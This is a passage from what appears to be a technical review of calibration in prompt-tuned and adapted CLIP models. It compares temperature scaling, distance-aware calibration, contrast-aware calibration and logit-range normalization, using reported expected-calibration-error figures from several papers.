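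expected confidence = ∫ sigmoid(√2 · σ · u) · √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) du, for u from 0 to infinity

Increasing σ raises the sigmoid at every positive u, so the expected confidence also rises, from about 0.73 at σ = 1 to about 0.83 at σ = 2.

The proof is correct, but it covers only a small part of the argument because it starts from the spread of the logits. Wang, Li and Wei state without proof that a wider spread of text embeddings produces a wider spread of logits. The proposition would support the rival view of Murugesan and colleagues equally well. They attribute miscalibration to growing logit ranges, and their explanation doesn't require the text embeddings to move apart.

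The assumptions are also far from CLIP's situation. One is that the two logits are independent, which is unlikely because both come from the same image. If they rise and fall together, each can vary more from image to image without changing the difference between them. Another is that the logits have the same mean, so neither class has an advantage, whereas in a useful classifier the correct class usually has the higher logit. The proposition doesn't involve the correct class, so it applies to confidence but not accuracy.

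### Does moving away from images push the names apart?

The weakest step is the inference that names moving away from an image also move away from each other. Two wrong names can both move away from an image and stay just as close to each other. In the earlier example, the three breeds have similarities of 0.28, 0.27 and 0.26 to the image. If each pair of names has a cosine similarity of 0.8, lowering the two wrong names' similarities to the image by 0.02 each, with the rest of their geometry unchanged, raises the confidence from 0.67 to 0.94. The distances between the names grow by only about half a percent. The names could also spread far apart in directions at right angles to the image without changing its logits.

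A better version of this step uses images of more than one class. With two trained breeds, training on images of the first pulls the first breed's text embedding toward them and pushes the second's away, and images of the second do the reverse. The difference between the two text embeddings therefore moves in the direction of the difference between the breeds' average image embeddings. If the model can already tell the breeds apart, the text difference already points roughly that way, so further training lengthens it and the text embeddings separate. This argument works for trained classes if the shared context vectors allow that movement. It doesn't guarantee that new classes separate, and the only support for that is the measured rise in divergence.

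Wider spacing between names doesn't always harm calibration either. *C-TPT* (2024), a paper on tuning prompts at test time, reports that prompts with more widely dispersed text embeddings were better calibrated. It measures dispersion as the average distance from each class name to the centre of all of them. This differs from the average distance to the nearest neighbours, and names can be widely dispersed overall but still contain tight clusters, so the two findings don't strictly contradict each other. But since more spread doesn't always mean worse calibration, the effect must depend on the direction in which the names move and on whether the movement also helps the model choose the right one.

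### Methods that change the image features

The argument assumes fixed image embeddings, so it can't fully explain methods that change them. Wang, Li and Wei tested visual prompt tuning (VPT), which trains extra vectors in the image encoder, and CLIP-Adapter, which they applied to the image features. The table shows the ECE they reported on new classes for these two methods, as well as for the frozen model and CoOp.

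| Dataset | Frozen model (%) | VPT (%) | CLIP-Adapter (%) | CoOp (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 4.91 | 8.20 | 6.55 | 19.84 |
| StanfordCars | 3.31 | 1.93 | 5.73 | 11.81 |
| DTD | 8.89 | 13.04 | 7.45 | 26.49 |
| UCF101 | 5.52 | 4.79 | 7.09 | 18.09 |
| Average | 5.66 | 6.99 | 6.71 | 19.06 |

These results support the text-drift explanation, although Wang, Li and Wei don't use them that way. Changing only the image features raised the average calibration error by little more than a point, while CoOp more than tripled it. VPT trained for only 5 epochs, which may have limited the increase, but CLIP-Adapter trained for 200, as CoOp did. However, VPT's error rose by about 4 points on textures and 3 on flowers, so miscalibration can occur without any change in the text features.

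For such methods, Wang, Li and Wei propose a similar remedy on the image side, a training penalty that uses unrelated images from ImageNet. It lowered the average new-class ECE to 5.58% for VPT and 5.14% for CLIP-Adapter. It is less clear why the penalty works, because the evidence that it limits drift in the image features is mixed. When they compared CLIP-Adapter's image features with the frozen model's on textures, the penalty reduced the Wasserstein distance between them from 1.48 to 1.01 but increased the maximum mean discrepancy, another measure of the distance between distributions, from 0.39 to 0.84.

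Text distance seems to explain less of the calibration error when both encoders change. Wang and colleagues found that FLYP, which fine-tunes both, had an average new-class ECE of 13.27%, close to CoOp's 13.84%. Their correction based on text distance reduced CoOp's error by 6.8 percentage points but FLYP's by only 2.9.

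## Why a temperature fitted on trained classes fails on new ones

The usual repair for a miscalibrated classifier ignores where the class names lie. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, T:

p(c | x) = exp(logit of c / T) / sum of exp(logit of j / T) over all classes j

A T above 1 narrows the gaps between logits and lowers confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. The order of the logits doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same. To find T, the user sets aside some labelled images as a calibration set and picks the value with the lowest cross-entropy loss on them. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the condition for the best T:

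average logit of the correct class = average over images of [sum of p(j | x) · (logit of j) over all classes j]

The right-hand side is the average logit the correct class would have if the model's probabilities were right. If the correct class's actual average logit is higher, the model is underconfident and the fit moves T below 1.

Fitting a temperature requires labelled images, and a user who has adapted CLIP has none for the new classes. Wang and colleagues therefore calibrated on held-out images from the half of each dataset's classes used for training. The fitted temperature T corrects miscalibration on those classes and applies the same correction to the new ones.

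On ImageNet, ProDA was underconfident on the trained classes, and temperature scaling lowered its ECE there from 4.82% to 1.94%. The same temperature also raised its confidence on the new classes, which made it overconfident there and increased ECE from 1.59% to 3.90%.

A small correction on the trained classes can also become a larger one on the new classes. Suppose a model choosing between two classes reports a confidence of 0.95 on trained classes and is right 97% of the time. Raising 0.95 to 0.97 takes a T of about 0.85. The same T raises a confidence of 0.80 on new classes to 0.84, a correction of nearly 4 points instead of 2. This happens because softmax flattens out near 1, so changing the confidence there takes a large change in the logits.

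The table gives the averages that Wang and colleagues found in 2024 over the 11 standard datasets. Its last column shows density-ratio calibration, which also learns its correction from trained classes.

| Model | Trained-class ECE (%) | Trained, after temperature scaling | New-class ECE (%) | New, after temperature scaling | New, after density-ratio calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 3.58 | 3.76 | 4.43 | 5.20 | 5.01 |
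| MaPLe | 2.76 | 2.55 | 5.77 | 6.68 | 8.89 |
| CoOp | 2.95 | 2.57 | 13.84 | 12.95 | 15.23 |
| CoCoOp | 3.71 | 3.25 | 6.29 | 9.18 | 8.40 |
| PromptSRC | 3.76 | 2.52 | 3.84 | 6.77 | 8.40 |
| ProDA | 5.11 | 3.05 | 4.27 | 7.70 | 7.99 |
| ProGrad | 5.76 | 2.46 | 4.22 | 10.25 | 14.53 |
| KgCoOp | 5.83 | 2.80 | 4.36 | 8.49 | 8.97 |

Temperature scaling helped ProGrad, KgCoOp and ProDA most on the trained classes and hurt them most on the new ones. These methods had the largest calibration errors on trained classes, so there was more to correct. ProGrad and KgCoOp use the frozen model as a teacher, which keeps their confidence low on trained classes and reasonable on new ones. Temperature scaling raises their confidence to fit the trained classes, which makes it too high on the new ones.

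Fitting a temperature lowered CoOp's average new-class ECE slightly, from 13.84% to 12.95%, but only because of the textures dataset. ECE on textures dropped from 26.86% to 10.67%, presumably because CoOp was overconfident on both the trained and the new classes, so the fitted temperature lowered confidence on both. Without textures, the average would have risen from 12.5% to 13.2%. On flowers, ECE rose from 18.34% to 25.16%.

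Wang and colleagues also fitted CoOp's temperature on labelled images of the new classes, which a real user wouldn't have. New-class ECE fell to 7.56%, but trained-class ECE rose from 2.95% to 13.05%, because a single temperature can't lower confidence on the new classes without also lowering it on the trained ones. The remaining 7.56% also suggests that one temperature doesn't suit all the new classes of a dataset equally well.

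### Binning and density-ratio calibration

Binning methods replace the model's probabilities with frequencies observed on the calibration images. Histogram binning groups the images into bins by confidence and replaces each confidence with the accuracy in its bin. If the model was right on 80% of the calibration images in the bin around 0.9, the method assigns a confidence of 0.80 to later images in that bin. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, and multi-isotonic regression fits one such function to the probabilities of all the classes together.

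Wang and colleagues report no new-class results for these methods, because the methods take the probabilities of the trained classes as input. A correction learned separately for each class cannot be applied to a class without calibration images. A user could instead bin only the confidence of the predicted class, whatever that class is, but the stored accuracies would still come from trained classes. On new textures, CoOp was right about half the time at confidences around 0.9, which cannot be learned from its accuracies on trained textures.

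Binning also needs many calibration images. With 25,000 for ImageNet, multi-isotonic regression lowered ProDA's trained-class ECE from 4.82% to 0.82%. Most of the other datasets had a few hundred images or fewer, and EuroSAT had 20. Averaged over all 11 datasets, isotonic regression raised CoOp's ECE on trained classes from 2.95% to about 7.9%, and histogram binning raised it to about 4.7%. Even temperature scaling, which fits only one number, worsened trained-class calibration for every method on Food101 and UCF101, where the calibration sets had 204 images each.

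Density-ratio calibration uses both the model's confidence and how close an image lies to its neighbours. From the calibration images, it estimates how common each combination of the two is among correct and wrong predictions, then converts the ratio into a new confidence. It can be applied to new classes, but the correct and wrong predictions it uses for these estimates again come from the trained classes. For ProDA on ImageNet, it lowered trained-class ECE to 0.73% but raised new-class ECE to 3.86%, almost the same failure as temperature scaling. On the satellite images, ProGrad's new-class ECE reached 69.06%, which accounts for much of its poor average in the table.

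### Distance-aware calibration

Wang and colleagues linked distant class names to overconfidence, which temperature scaling did not reduce. Distance-aware calibration (DAC) builds on this link by giving each new class its own temperature, without needing labelled images. It lowers confidence more for classes whose names tuning moved further from the names of the trained classes.

Let d be the average distance from a new class's text embedding to its five nearest trained-class embeddings in the frozen model, and d′ the same average after tuning. Proximity is exp(−distance), so the ratio of tuned to frozen proximity is

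γ = exp(−d′) / exp(−d) = exp(−(d′ − d))

For each test image, DAC looks up γ for the predicted class and multiplies all the logits by it:

corrected logit of c = γ(predicted class) · s · cos(z, w_c)

This is the same as dividing the logits by a temperature of exp(d′ − d). All the logits for an image are scaled by the same factor, so the predicted class stays the same. If that class is a trained one, γ is set to 1 and the logits don't change.

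If an image has similarities of 0.28, 0.26 and 0.24 to three breeds, the classifier's confidence is 0.87. If tuning increased the predicted breed's average distance from 0.6 to 0.9, then γ = exp(−0.3) = 0.74. Multiplying the logits of 28, 26 and 24 by γ reduces them to about 20.7, 19.3 and 17.8, and the confidence falls to 0.78.

DAC lowered CoOp's average new-class ECE from 13.84% to 7.00%, slightly below the 7.56% that temperature scaling reached with labelled images of the new classes. The biggest improvements came where CoOp was most overconfident. On textures, the gap between confidence and accuracy at confidences around 0.9 shrank from 41.6 to 11.4 points. But on aircraft the ECE was still 17.38% with DAC. Wang and colleagues found that varying the number of neighbours from 1 to 10 made little difference on textures and scenes.

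KgCoOp barely improved, from 4.36% to 4.32%. Its training penalty limits how far the text embeddings move, so γ stays near 1. KgCoOp also had little overconfidence to remove.

Adding density-ratio calibration to DAC lowered CoOp's ECE on ImageNet to 3.29% for new classes and from 1.65% to 1.19% for trained classes, but raised inference time from 0.13 to 15.91 seconds. Wang and colleagues report the combination only for ImageNet, which is a favourable case. Density-ratio calibration alone improved CoOp's calibration there but worsened it on seven of the other ten datasets.

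### A correction that never sees accuracy

DAC's formula does not take into account how often the model is right. The strength of its correction depends on measuring proximity as exp(−distance), and other measures would be just as reasonable. With exp(−2 · distance), the γ in the example would be 0.55 and the confidence would fall to 0.69 instead of 0.78. Finding out which is better would require labelled images of the new classes.

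DAC also lowers confidence when the new names move in ways that don't cause overconfidence. If they drift uniformly away from the trained names, for example, the probabilities barely change, but every γ falls below 1, so DAC would make a well-calibrated model underconfident. DAC is therefore most useful for methods like CoOp, which are so overconfident that almost any cut in confidence helps, and riskier for methods that are already close to calibrated.

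Two later studies that proposed rival methods found this pattern. *M-PFT* (Ahamed, Ansaff and colleagues, 2026) compared DAC with its own training penalty on nine tuning methods and the ten datasets other than ImageNet. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested DAC on five methods and all 11 datasets. Each cell in the table gives the average new-class ECE before and after DAC.

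| Method | Wang and colleagues (%) | Ahamed and colleagues (%) | Lv and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 13.84 → 7.00 | 12.63 → 7.13 | – |
| ProDA | 4.27 → 3.99 | 9.03 → 4.15 | – |
| MaPLe | 5.77 → 4.61 | 6.18 → 4.86 | 7.80 → 5.91 |
| CoCoOp | 6.29 → 4.82 | 5.55 → 5.15 | 5.44 → 5.70 |
| PromptSRC | 3.84 → 3.63 | 4.57 → 3.81 | 4.29 → 4.55 |
| ProGrad | 4.22 → 3.74 | 4.52 → 3.91 | 5.04 → 6.13 |
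| KgCoOp | 4.36 → 4.32 | 3.90 → 4.57 | 3.98 → 4.11 |

(Before calibration, the 2026 figures for CoCoOp and ProDA are identical to those of Sharifdeen and colleagues, so the later paper probably reused them.)

The large gain for CoOp holds up. Ahamed and colleagues found that DAC lowered the average ECE over all nine methods from 5.98% to 4.70%, but raised it for KgCoOp and two newer methods, HiCroPL (3.69% to 3.75%) and MMRL (3.72% to 4.95%). All three already had an ECE below 4%. Lv and colleagues found that DAC helped only MaPLe, the worst calibrated of the five methods they tested.

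Lv and colleagues' results for CoCoOp show how the averages arise. On aircraft, where CoCoOp was badly calibrated, DAC lowered ECE from 13.43% to 3.52%. But it raised ECE from 1.62% to 7.85% on ImageNet and from 1.73% to 8.28% on human actions. Wang and colleagues had found small improvements on both of these datasets. The results may differ because Lv and colleagues trained CoCoOp for 20 epochs and Wang and colleagues for 10. The longer training could have moved the class-name embeddings further, causing DAC to reduce confidence more.

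DAC also requires the user to know which classes were trained. Someone who receives a learned prompt without the original class list can't compute γ. The standard test lists trained and new classes separately, so it is clear which predictions to correct. When one list mixes them, the model may classify a new breed as a trained one, and DAC doesn't correct the confidence of that prediction. It also does nothing under covariate shift, where every class is a trained one.

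### Contrast-Aware Calibration

Contrast-Aware Calibration (CAC) replaces the distances between class names with the change that tuning makes to each image's scores. Lv and colleagues introduced it in January 2025 and later renamed it Shift-Aware Calibration. They attribute miscalibration to tuning that moves the model's outputs further from the frozen model's than the gain in accuracy justifies.

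When MaPLe was trained on StanfordCars, accuracy at first rose quickly, the outputs stayed close to the frozen model's, and ECE fell. Accuracy on the trained classes then levelled off, but the outputs kept moving away from the frozen model's and ECE began to rise. Late in training, accuracy on the new classes declined and ECE increased markedly on both the trained and the new classes. This is one method on one dataset, and ECE and the distance from the frozen model's outputs could both be rising simply because training continues.

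Their broader evidence has the same weakness. They measured the mutual information between the average output change and ECE during training, for five methods on four datasets, and every value was positive, from 0.34 to 0.89. But mutual information is never negative, and it doesn't show whether a larger change goes with a higher or a lower ECE. Any two quantities that drift steadily during training will also have some mutual information.

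For each image, CAC computes the average absolute change in its similarity to the N class names on the list:

z = (1/N) · sum over classes c of |tuned similarity of c − frozen similarity of c|

γ = α · exp(−k · z), with α = 1.10 and k = 15

(Here z is a single number, not the image embedding used earlier.) The method then multiplies the logits by γ, as in DAC. If an image's similarities changed by about 0.006 on average, γ is 1 and its confidence stays the same. Smaller changes raise confidence and larger ones lower it. The published results also use γ² in place of γ when γ is below 0.9 or above 1.

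Suppose the tuned similarities to the three breeds are again 0.28, 0.26 and 0.24, and they differ from the frozen ones by 0.02 on average. Then γ is 0.81, which squares to about 0.66, and the confidence falls from 0.87 to 0.75. If the tuned similarities were the same as the frozen ones, γ would be 1.10, which squares to 1.21, and the confidence would rise to 0.91.

CAC lowered new-class ECE for all five methods that Lv and colleagues tested:

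| Method | New-class ECE (%), uncalibrated | CAC without squaring | CAC with squaring | Trained-class ECE (%), uncalibrated | CAC with squaring | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoOp | 5.44 | 4.72 | 4.24 | 3.60 | 3.05 | 3.42 |
| KgCoOp | 3.98 | 3.97 | 3.85 | 5.87 | 4.10 | 3.01 |
| MaPLe | 7.80 | 6.57 | 5.35 | 2.80 | 2.50 | 2.64 |
| ProGrad | 5.04 | 4.44 | 4.04 | 5.93 | 4.17 | 3.06 |
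| PromptSRC | 4.29 | 4.71 | 3.47 | 3.74 | 2.75 | 2.86 |

The average over the five fell from 5.31% to 4.19% on the new classes. CAC also improved calibration on the trained classes, which DAC leaves alone, and came close to temperature scaling there without using labels. The squaring accounts for more than half of the average gain on new classes, and without it PromptSRC got worse. It also introduces a jump, since a γ just above 0.9 is unchanged and one just below becomes about 0.81. Two nearly identical images can therefore get noticeably different confidences.

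Lv and colleagues left CoOp out because of its low accuracy, so CAC has no result to set against DAC's largest success.

CAC isn't fitted to accuracy on new classes either. Removing either of its two constants raised new-class ECE well above the uncalibrated level for every method (for CoCoOp, from 5.44% to more than 9%). Lv and colleagues recommend using reliability diagrams to set α, raising it for underconfident models and lowering it for overconfident ones. But drawing those diagrams for new classes requires labels the user doesn't have.

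The formula's assumptions are easiest to see when CAC is applied to the frozen model. Nothing has changed, so z is 0 and CAC raises every confidence. This helped on pets and cars but raised new-class ECE from 2.10% to 5.92% on ImageNet and from 6.57% to 10.99% on aircraft. CAC also responds to changes that don't affect the probabilities. For example, if tuning raises an image's similarity to every class name by 0.02, softmax gives the same confidence as before, but CAC lowers it.

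Unlike DAC, CAC does not need a list of trained classes, so it also works under covariate shift. Lv and colleagues report that it lowered average ECE over the five methods from 4.22% to 3.27% in tests on shifted images, with the largest drop for KgCoOp, from 4.49% to 2.96%. When they applied the learned prompts to different datasets, the drop was much smaller, from 4.25% to 3.99%.

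## The view that growing logit ranges cause overconfidence

In 2024, Murugesan and colleagues compared only the largest and smallest logits for each image. They attributed overconfidence to growth in the difference between the two, called the logit range. This explanation could also cover adapters that change the image features. Contrast-Aware Calibration later compared an image's tuned and frozen scores for every class on the list.

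### Where each adapter changes the logits

For CLIP-Adapter, the mix of original and transformed image features is

new image embedding = (1 − r) · z + r · layers(z)

where r is a mixing ratio between 0 and 1. For TaskRes, the corrected text embedding is

new text embedding of c = w_c + a · correction for c

where a is a fixed weight. TIP-Adapter changes the logits directly, raising the score of a class when the test image resembles that class's stored images:

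new logit of c = frozen logit of c + b · (total similarity to the stored images of c)

The weight b and the number of stored images determine the size of the added term, which can be much larger than the usual gaps between CLIP's logits. *TCLA* (2026) describes a variant, TIP-Adapter-F, that also trains the stored features. Murugesan and colleagues used this variant in the results below.

TaskRes and TIP-Adapter can adapt only to classes with labelled images, so the usual test on new classes doesn't suit them. Murugesan and colleagues tested them under covariate shift instead.

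### Norm and range

Wei, Xie and colleagues argued in 2022 that ordinary classifiers become overconfident because the norm, or length, of their logit vector grows. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared logits. The vector's direction alone determines the predicted class. Once a model classifies a training image correctly, training can keep lowering the cross-entropy loss by lengthening the vector without changing its direction.

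Murugesan and colleagues reject the norm as the cause for CLIP, using two short propositions. The first adds the same positive number a to every logit (assuming that none is negative). The softmax probability of class k becomes

exp(l_k + a) / sum of exp(l_j + a) = exp(l_k) / sum of exp(l_j)

because exp(a) cancels. The norm has grown, but the confidence is the same. The second proposition multiplies every logit by a number a greater than 1. If k is the predicted class, its confidence is

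1 / sum over j of exp(−a · (l_k − l_j))

Multiplying all the logits by a factor a > 1 increases their range by that factor. It also widens every gap between the top logit and a lower one. The softmax confidence is 1 divided by the sum of exp(−gap) over all classes, where the top class has a gap of 0, so wider gaps shrink the sum and raise the confidence.

On the shifted versions of ImageNet, wherever adaptation had worsened calibration, the norm was smaller and the logit range larger than in the frozen model. This counts against the norm as an explanation.

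The logit norm is a poor measure for CLIP because it mostly reflects the logits' shared level. With 1,000 classes and similarities around 0.20, each logit is about 20 and the norm is about 632. If tuning lowers every similarity by 0.02, the norm falls to about 569 but the probabilities don't change.

But the second proposition gives no reason to prefer the range over other measures of spread. Scaling up the logits also raises their standard deviation, their norm and the margin of a correct prediction. Subtracting the average logit, which doesn't change the softmax output, would make even the norm a measure of spread. The propositions show that confidence depends on the differences between logits, but not which differences matter.

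### Three ways to restore the frozen range

Murugesan and colleagues propose three fixes, all of which use the frozen model's logits for the same image as a reference. Let R₀ be the frozen model's range for that image and R the adapted model's. Training-time normalization, which they call ZS-Norm, rescales the adapted logits before computing the cross-entropy loss:

normalized logit of c = (R₀ / R) · (logit of c − smallest adapted logit) + smallest frozen logit

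The rescaled logits run exactly from the frozen model's smallest logit to its largest.

The range penalty keeps the logits as they are but adds a cost for leaving the frozen model's limits:

loss = cross-entropy + λ · sum of [max(0, logit of c − largest frozen logit) + max(0, smallest frozen logit − logit of c)]

The sum runs over all training images and classes, and λ is 10 in every experiment. The term can also penalize harmless changes. For example, if adaptation raises the frozen logits from 28, 27 and 26 to 30, 29 and 28, the probabilities stay the same but the penalty is 3λ.

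Sample-adaptive logit scaling (SaLS) applies the normalization formula only at test time. Because adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, this is equivalent to dividing each image's logits by a temperature specific to that image, R / R₀. SaLS needs no labels and never changes the predicted class. If the frozen logits for the three breeds are 28, 27 and 26 and the tuned ones are 28, 26 and 24, the range has doubled from 2 to 4, so SaLS halves the tuned logits and the confidence falls from 0.87 back to 0.67. For CoOp, SaLS adds little computation because the frozen and tuned models share the same image embedding. Unlike Contrast-Aware Calibration, SaLS makes no correction when tuning shifts all the similarities by the same amount.

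### Results on shifted images

The table gives Murugesan and colleagues' averages over the four shifted ImageNet sets with CLIP ViT-B/16. The "text-initialized classifier" is a linear classifier on CLIP's image features, initialized with the text embeddings.

| Model | Accuracy (%), no fix | ECE (%), no fix | Training-time normalization | Range penalty | SaLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 57.15 | 4.78 | – | – | – |
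| CLIP-Adapter | 50.61 | 7.82 | 12.53 | 6.38 | 4.38 |
| TaskRes | 58.01 | 7.52 | 5.72 | 6.65 | 6.21 |
| TIP-Adapter-F | 35.86 | 63.63 | 58.27 | 40.98 | 44.37 |
| Text-initialized classifier | 53.58 | 12.93 | 7.08 | 10.89 | 8.81 |
| CoOp | 58.41 | 6.61 | 4.35 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| CoCoOp | 59.74 | 4.83 | 3.94 | 3.89 | 4.81 |

(The paper prints TIP-Adapter's average accuracy as 25.86%, but its four separate results average 35.86%.)

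All but one of the fixes lowered the ECE. They brought CoOp's ECE close to the frozen model's. SaLS had almost no effect on CoCoOp, which was hardly miscalibrated before the fix. CLIP-Adapter with SaLS had a slightly lower ECE than the frozen model but was 6.5 points less accurate, so the frozen model is the better choice for these images.

The exception is CLIP-Adapter with training-time normalization. Its ECE rose from 4.77% to 16.57% on V2 and from 1.43% to 17.68% on ImageNet-R, but fell from 16.20% to 4.19% on the hard photographs of ImageNet-A. A large general drop in confidence would produce this pattern. Murugesan and colleagues suspect that the method fails to control the range before normalization and so overfits the few training images. The formula supports the first part of this explanation, because doubling the raw logits also doubles R and leaves the normalized logits unchanged.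 The loss therefore does nothing to keep the raw range near the frozen model's, and the raw range determines the confidence once the normalization is removed.

SaLS also carries over the frozen model's miscalibration. It lowered CoOp's ECE from 3.75% to 1.14% on ImageNet-V2, from 7.65% to 5.94% on ImageNet-Sketch and from 14.41% to 9.82% on ImageNet-A, but raised it from 0.64% to 2.73% on ImageNet-R. The frozen model is probably underconfident on ImageNet-R, and restoring its logit range brings back some of that underconfidence.

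Murugesan and colleagues also tested the prompt learned on ImageNet on ten other datasets, most of whose class names did not appear in its training. SaLS lowered CoOp's average ECE from 6.48% to 4.45%, still above the frozen model's 3.75%. SaLS again made calibration worse where CoOp had improved it. On pets, CoOp had lowered the ECE from 4.88% to 1.54%, and SaLS raised it to 2.92%.

Results on the ResNet-50 version of CLIP give some further support to the view that the range of the logits, rather than their norm, causes overconfidence. TaskRes had an ECE of 11.25% without correction. Holding the logit norm constant during training raised it to 14.40%, while SaLS lowered it to 9.03%.

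### Halving and quartering the range

Murugesan and colleagues tested whether a smaller logit range would reduce overconfidence in ResNet-50 by setting the range in SaLS to a half and then a quarter of the frozen model's.

| Range after SaLS | CLIP-Adapter ECE (%) | CoOp ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen range | 8.95 | 7.82 |
| Half | 21.31 | 24.44 |
| Quarter | 31.51 | 37.72 |

The smaller ranges make the model underconfident. CoOp's accuracy in this test is 40.86%, so if the model is underconfident throughout, its average confidence at a quarter of the range is about 3%. SaLS preserves the order of the logits, so accuracy can't change here, although Murugesan and colleagues say that shrinking the range also harms classification.

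The frozen range is clearly better than half of it, but the test doesn't show that the frozen range is the best choice, because it included no ranges between half and full, and none above full. Any temperature that is far too high would produce the same failure.

### Equal ranges with different confidences

The range depends only on the largest and smallest logits, and the smallest hardly affects the confidence. The logits (10, 9, 0) and (10, 0, 0) both have a range of 10, but the confidence is 0.73 for the first set and 0.9999 for the second. Lowering the last logit of the first set from 0 to −10 doubles its range and leaves the confidence at 0.73.

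This matters for SaLS because a long list of classes usually includes some that have nothing to do with the image. Suppose the list with the three breeds also contains "teapot", with a frozen logit of 10, so that the frozen range is 18. If tuning changes the breeds' logits from 28, 27 and 26 to 28, 26 and 24 and leaves the teapot's at 10, the confidence rises from 0.67 to 0.87, but the range is still 18, so SaLS does nothing. If tuning instead keeps the breeds' logits the same and lowers the teapot's to 4, the confidence stays at 0.67 but the range grows to 24. SaLS then multiplies the logits by 0.75, which lowers the confidence to 0.59 although it needed no correction.

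TIP-Adapter shows the same problem on real images. With ViT-B/16 and no fix, its accuracy and ECE sum to 99.3–99.7% on each of the four test sets. It probably gives nearly every image a confidence close to 1, although it is right only about a third of the time. After SaLS, every image has exactly the frozen model's range, but the average ECE is still 44.37%. If TIP-Adapter is still overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence is about 80%. The frozen model has the same ranges, but its average confidence is at most 62%. The cache may raise one class's logit far above all the others, as in (10, 0, 0).

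The range penalty lowered ECE most on TIP-Adapter, by 22.7 points, and also raised accuracy there by 13.4 points, from 35.86% to 49.23%. If the model is overconfident at every confidence level both with and without the penalty, its average confidence fell by only 9.3 points, from 99.5% to 90.2%, so most of the ECE improvement came from higher accuracy.

TIP-Adapter's poor accuracy probably comes from unsuitable settings. With ResNet-50 it was about as accurate as the frozen model, and SaLS lowered its ECE from 19.04% to 8.13%. Murugesan and colleagues note that TIP-Adapter and CLIP-Adapter depend on specific settings, but did not tune these settings for each task. *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is* (2026) cites earlier work that found the leading adapters beat a simple linear classifier only when tuned for each task on a large labelled validation set. So although the ViT-B/16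 figures for TIP-Adapter are a useful test of the range explanation, they don't show how miscalibrated a well-tuned TIP-Adapter would be.

### SaLS without covariate shift

Murugesan and colleagues trained their adapters only on ImageNet. Later in 2024, Morales-Álvarez, Christodoulidis and colleagues tested SaLS on all 11 standard datasets in *BayesAdapter*, a paper proposing a Bayesian adapter. They trained on 1 to 32 labelled images from every class of each dataset and tested on ordinary images of the same classes, with three runs per setting. The test is not fully independent, since Jose Dolz co-wrote both papers.

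Besides TIP-Adapter and TaskRes, they tested four linear classifiers on CLIP's features. The plain one starts from random weights. CrossModal uses the class names as extra training examples, LP++ sets step sizes automatically, and CLAP starts from the text embeddings and adds a penalty for moving away from them. The ECEs in the table are averages over all datasets, numbers of images and runs.

| Adapter | Direction of error (ResNet-50) | ECE (%), ViT-B/16 | ECE (%), ResNet-50 | ECE (%), ResNet-50 with SaLS |
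|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain linear classifier | Overconfident | 20.22 | 24.31 | 24.87 |
| TIP-Adapter | Overconfident | 31.32 | 7.77 | 6.20 |
| TIP-Adapter-F | Overconfident | 29.38 | 5.87 | 9.04 |
| CrossModal | Underconfident | 3.89 | 4.61 | 9.71 |
| TaskRes | Underconfident | 4.48 | 5.73 | 10.45 |
| LP++ | Underconfident | 8.35 | 13.81 | 9.87 |
| CLAP | Underconfident | 5.35 | 6.59 | 10.33 |

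SaLS worsened calibration for five of the seven adapters and roughly doubled the ECE of CrossModal and TaskRes. Adaptive ECE gives nearly the same figures.

A likely reason is that training made the adapters more accurate while SaLS held their confidence near the frozen model's. With two classes, for example, the range is the gap between the two logits, so SaLS gives every image exactly the frozen model's confidence, however much the adapter has learned. On shifted images, where adaptation adds little accuracy or reduces it, the frozen model's confidence is a much better guide to the adapter's accuracy. Morales-Álvarez and colleagues don't report whether the adapters are overconfident or underconfident after SaLS, so this explanation remains an inference.

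The four underconfident adapters are also a problem for the range explanation itself. They all train on a cross-entropy loss, which is supposed to increase the logit range until the model is overconfident. SaLS improved LP++, the most underconfident adapter, which suggests that LP++ had a smaller range than the frozen model. SaLS gives all seven adapters the same range for each image, but their ECEs still run from 6.20% to 24.87%.

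CLAP's calibration got worse as the number of labelled images grew. Morales-Álvarez and colleagues attribute this to CLAP's penalty becoming too restrictive when there is more to learn.

Overconfidence and underconfidence both cause practical problems. Suppose a system accepts only predictions with at least 99% confidence, and at least 99% of those predictions must be correct. With ViT-B/16, the plain linear classifier and both versions of TIP-Adapter failed this requirement at 99% and at every lower threshold down to 80%. The underconfident adapters met it, but their predictions were accepted for few images: 17.3% for CrossModal, 14.9% for TaskRes, 12.5% for CLAP and 6.0% for LP++.

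### A later comparison on new classes

In 2026, Sharifdeen and colleagues compared training-time normalization with their own method on the standard split into trained and new classes. With CoOp, their method had lower ECE on new classes, most clearly on aircraft and cars. They object that normalization adjusts the overall spread of the logits but often fails to preserve the relations between classes in the embedding space. This is consistent with the formula, which sets the largest and smallest logits of each training image and leaves the order and spacing of the rest to the training loss. Normalization was a reasonable baseline because it had given CoOp its lowest ECE on the shifted ImageNet sets.

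## Holding learned prompts close to the frozen model

The range penalty restricts the logits, the last step before the confidence. Several prompt-learning methods act earlier, pulling the learned prompt back towards the hand-written one during training. They were designed to stop prompts from losing accuracy on new classes, and any benefit to calibration was incidental.

### KgCoOp's distance penalty

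Yao, Zhang and Xu noticed a pattern in CoOp's results on the 11 standard datasets. The further training had moved the text embeddings from those of the hand-written prompt, the larger the share of new-class accuracy CoOp lost. Textures had both the largest distance and the largest loss, about a fifth of the frozen model's accuracy. KgCoOp therefore adds the distance to the training loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λ · (1/N) · sum over trained classes c of ‖w_c − frozen w_c‖²

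Here N is the number of trained classes, and λ is 8. For unit vectors, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 · cosine similarity, so the penalty falls as the learned and frozen embeddings become more similar. Wang, Li and Wei print the penalty as λ times the average cosine similarity, without a minus sign, but minimising it as printed would push the embeddings apart. KgCoOp needs to compute the frozen embeddings only once, and it trains as fast as CoOp.

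On ImageNet, the average squared distance was 0.18 without the penalty and 0.006 at λ = 8, corresponding to cosine similarities of about 0.91 and 0.997. A squared distance of 0.006 is a distance of about 0.077, which can change a class's logit by up to 7.7 because the logit scale is 100. Gaps of one or two logits determine most of the confidences in the examples so far, so KgCoOp can still change its predictions substantially at λ = 8.

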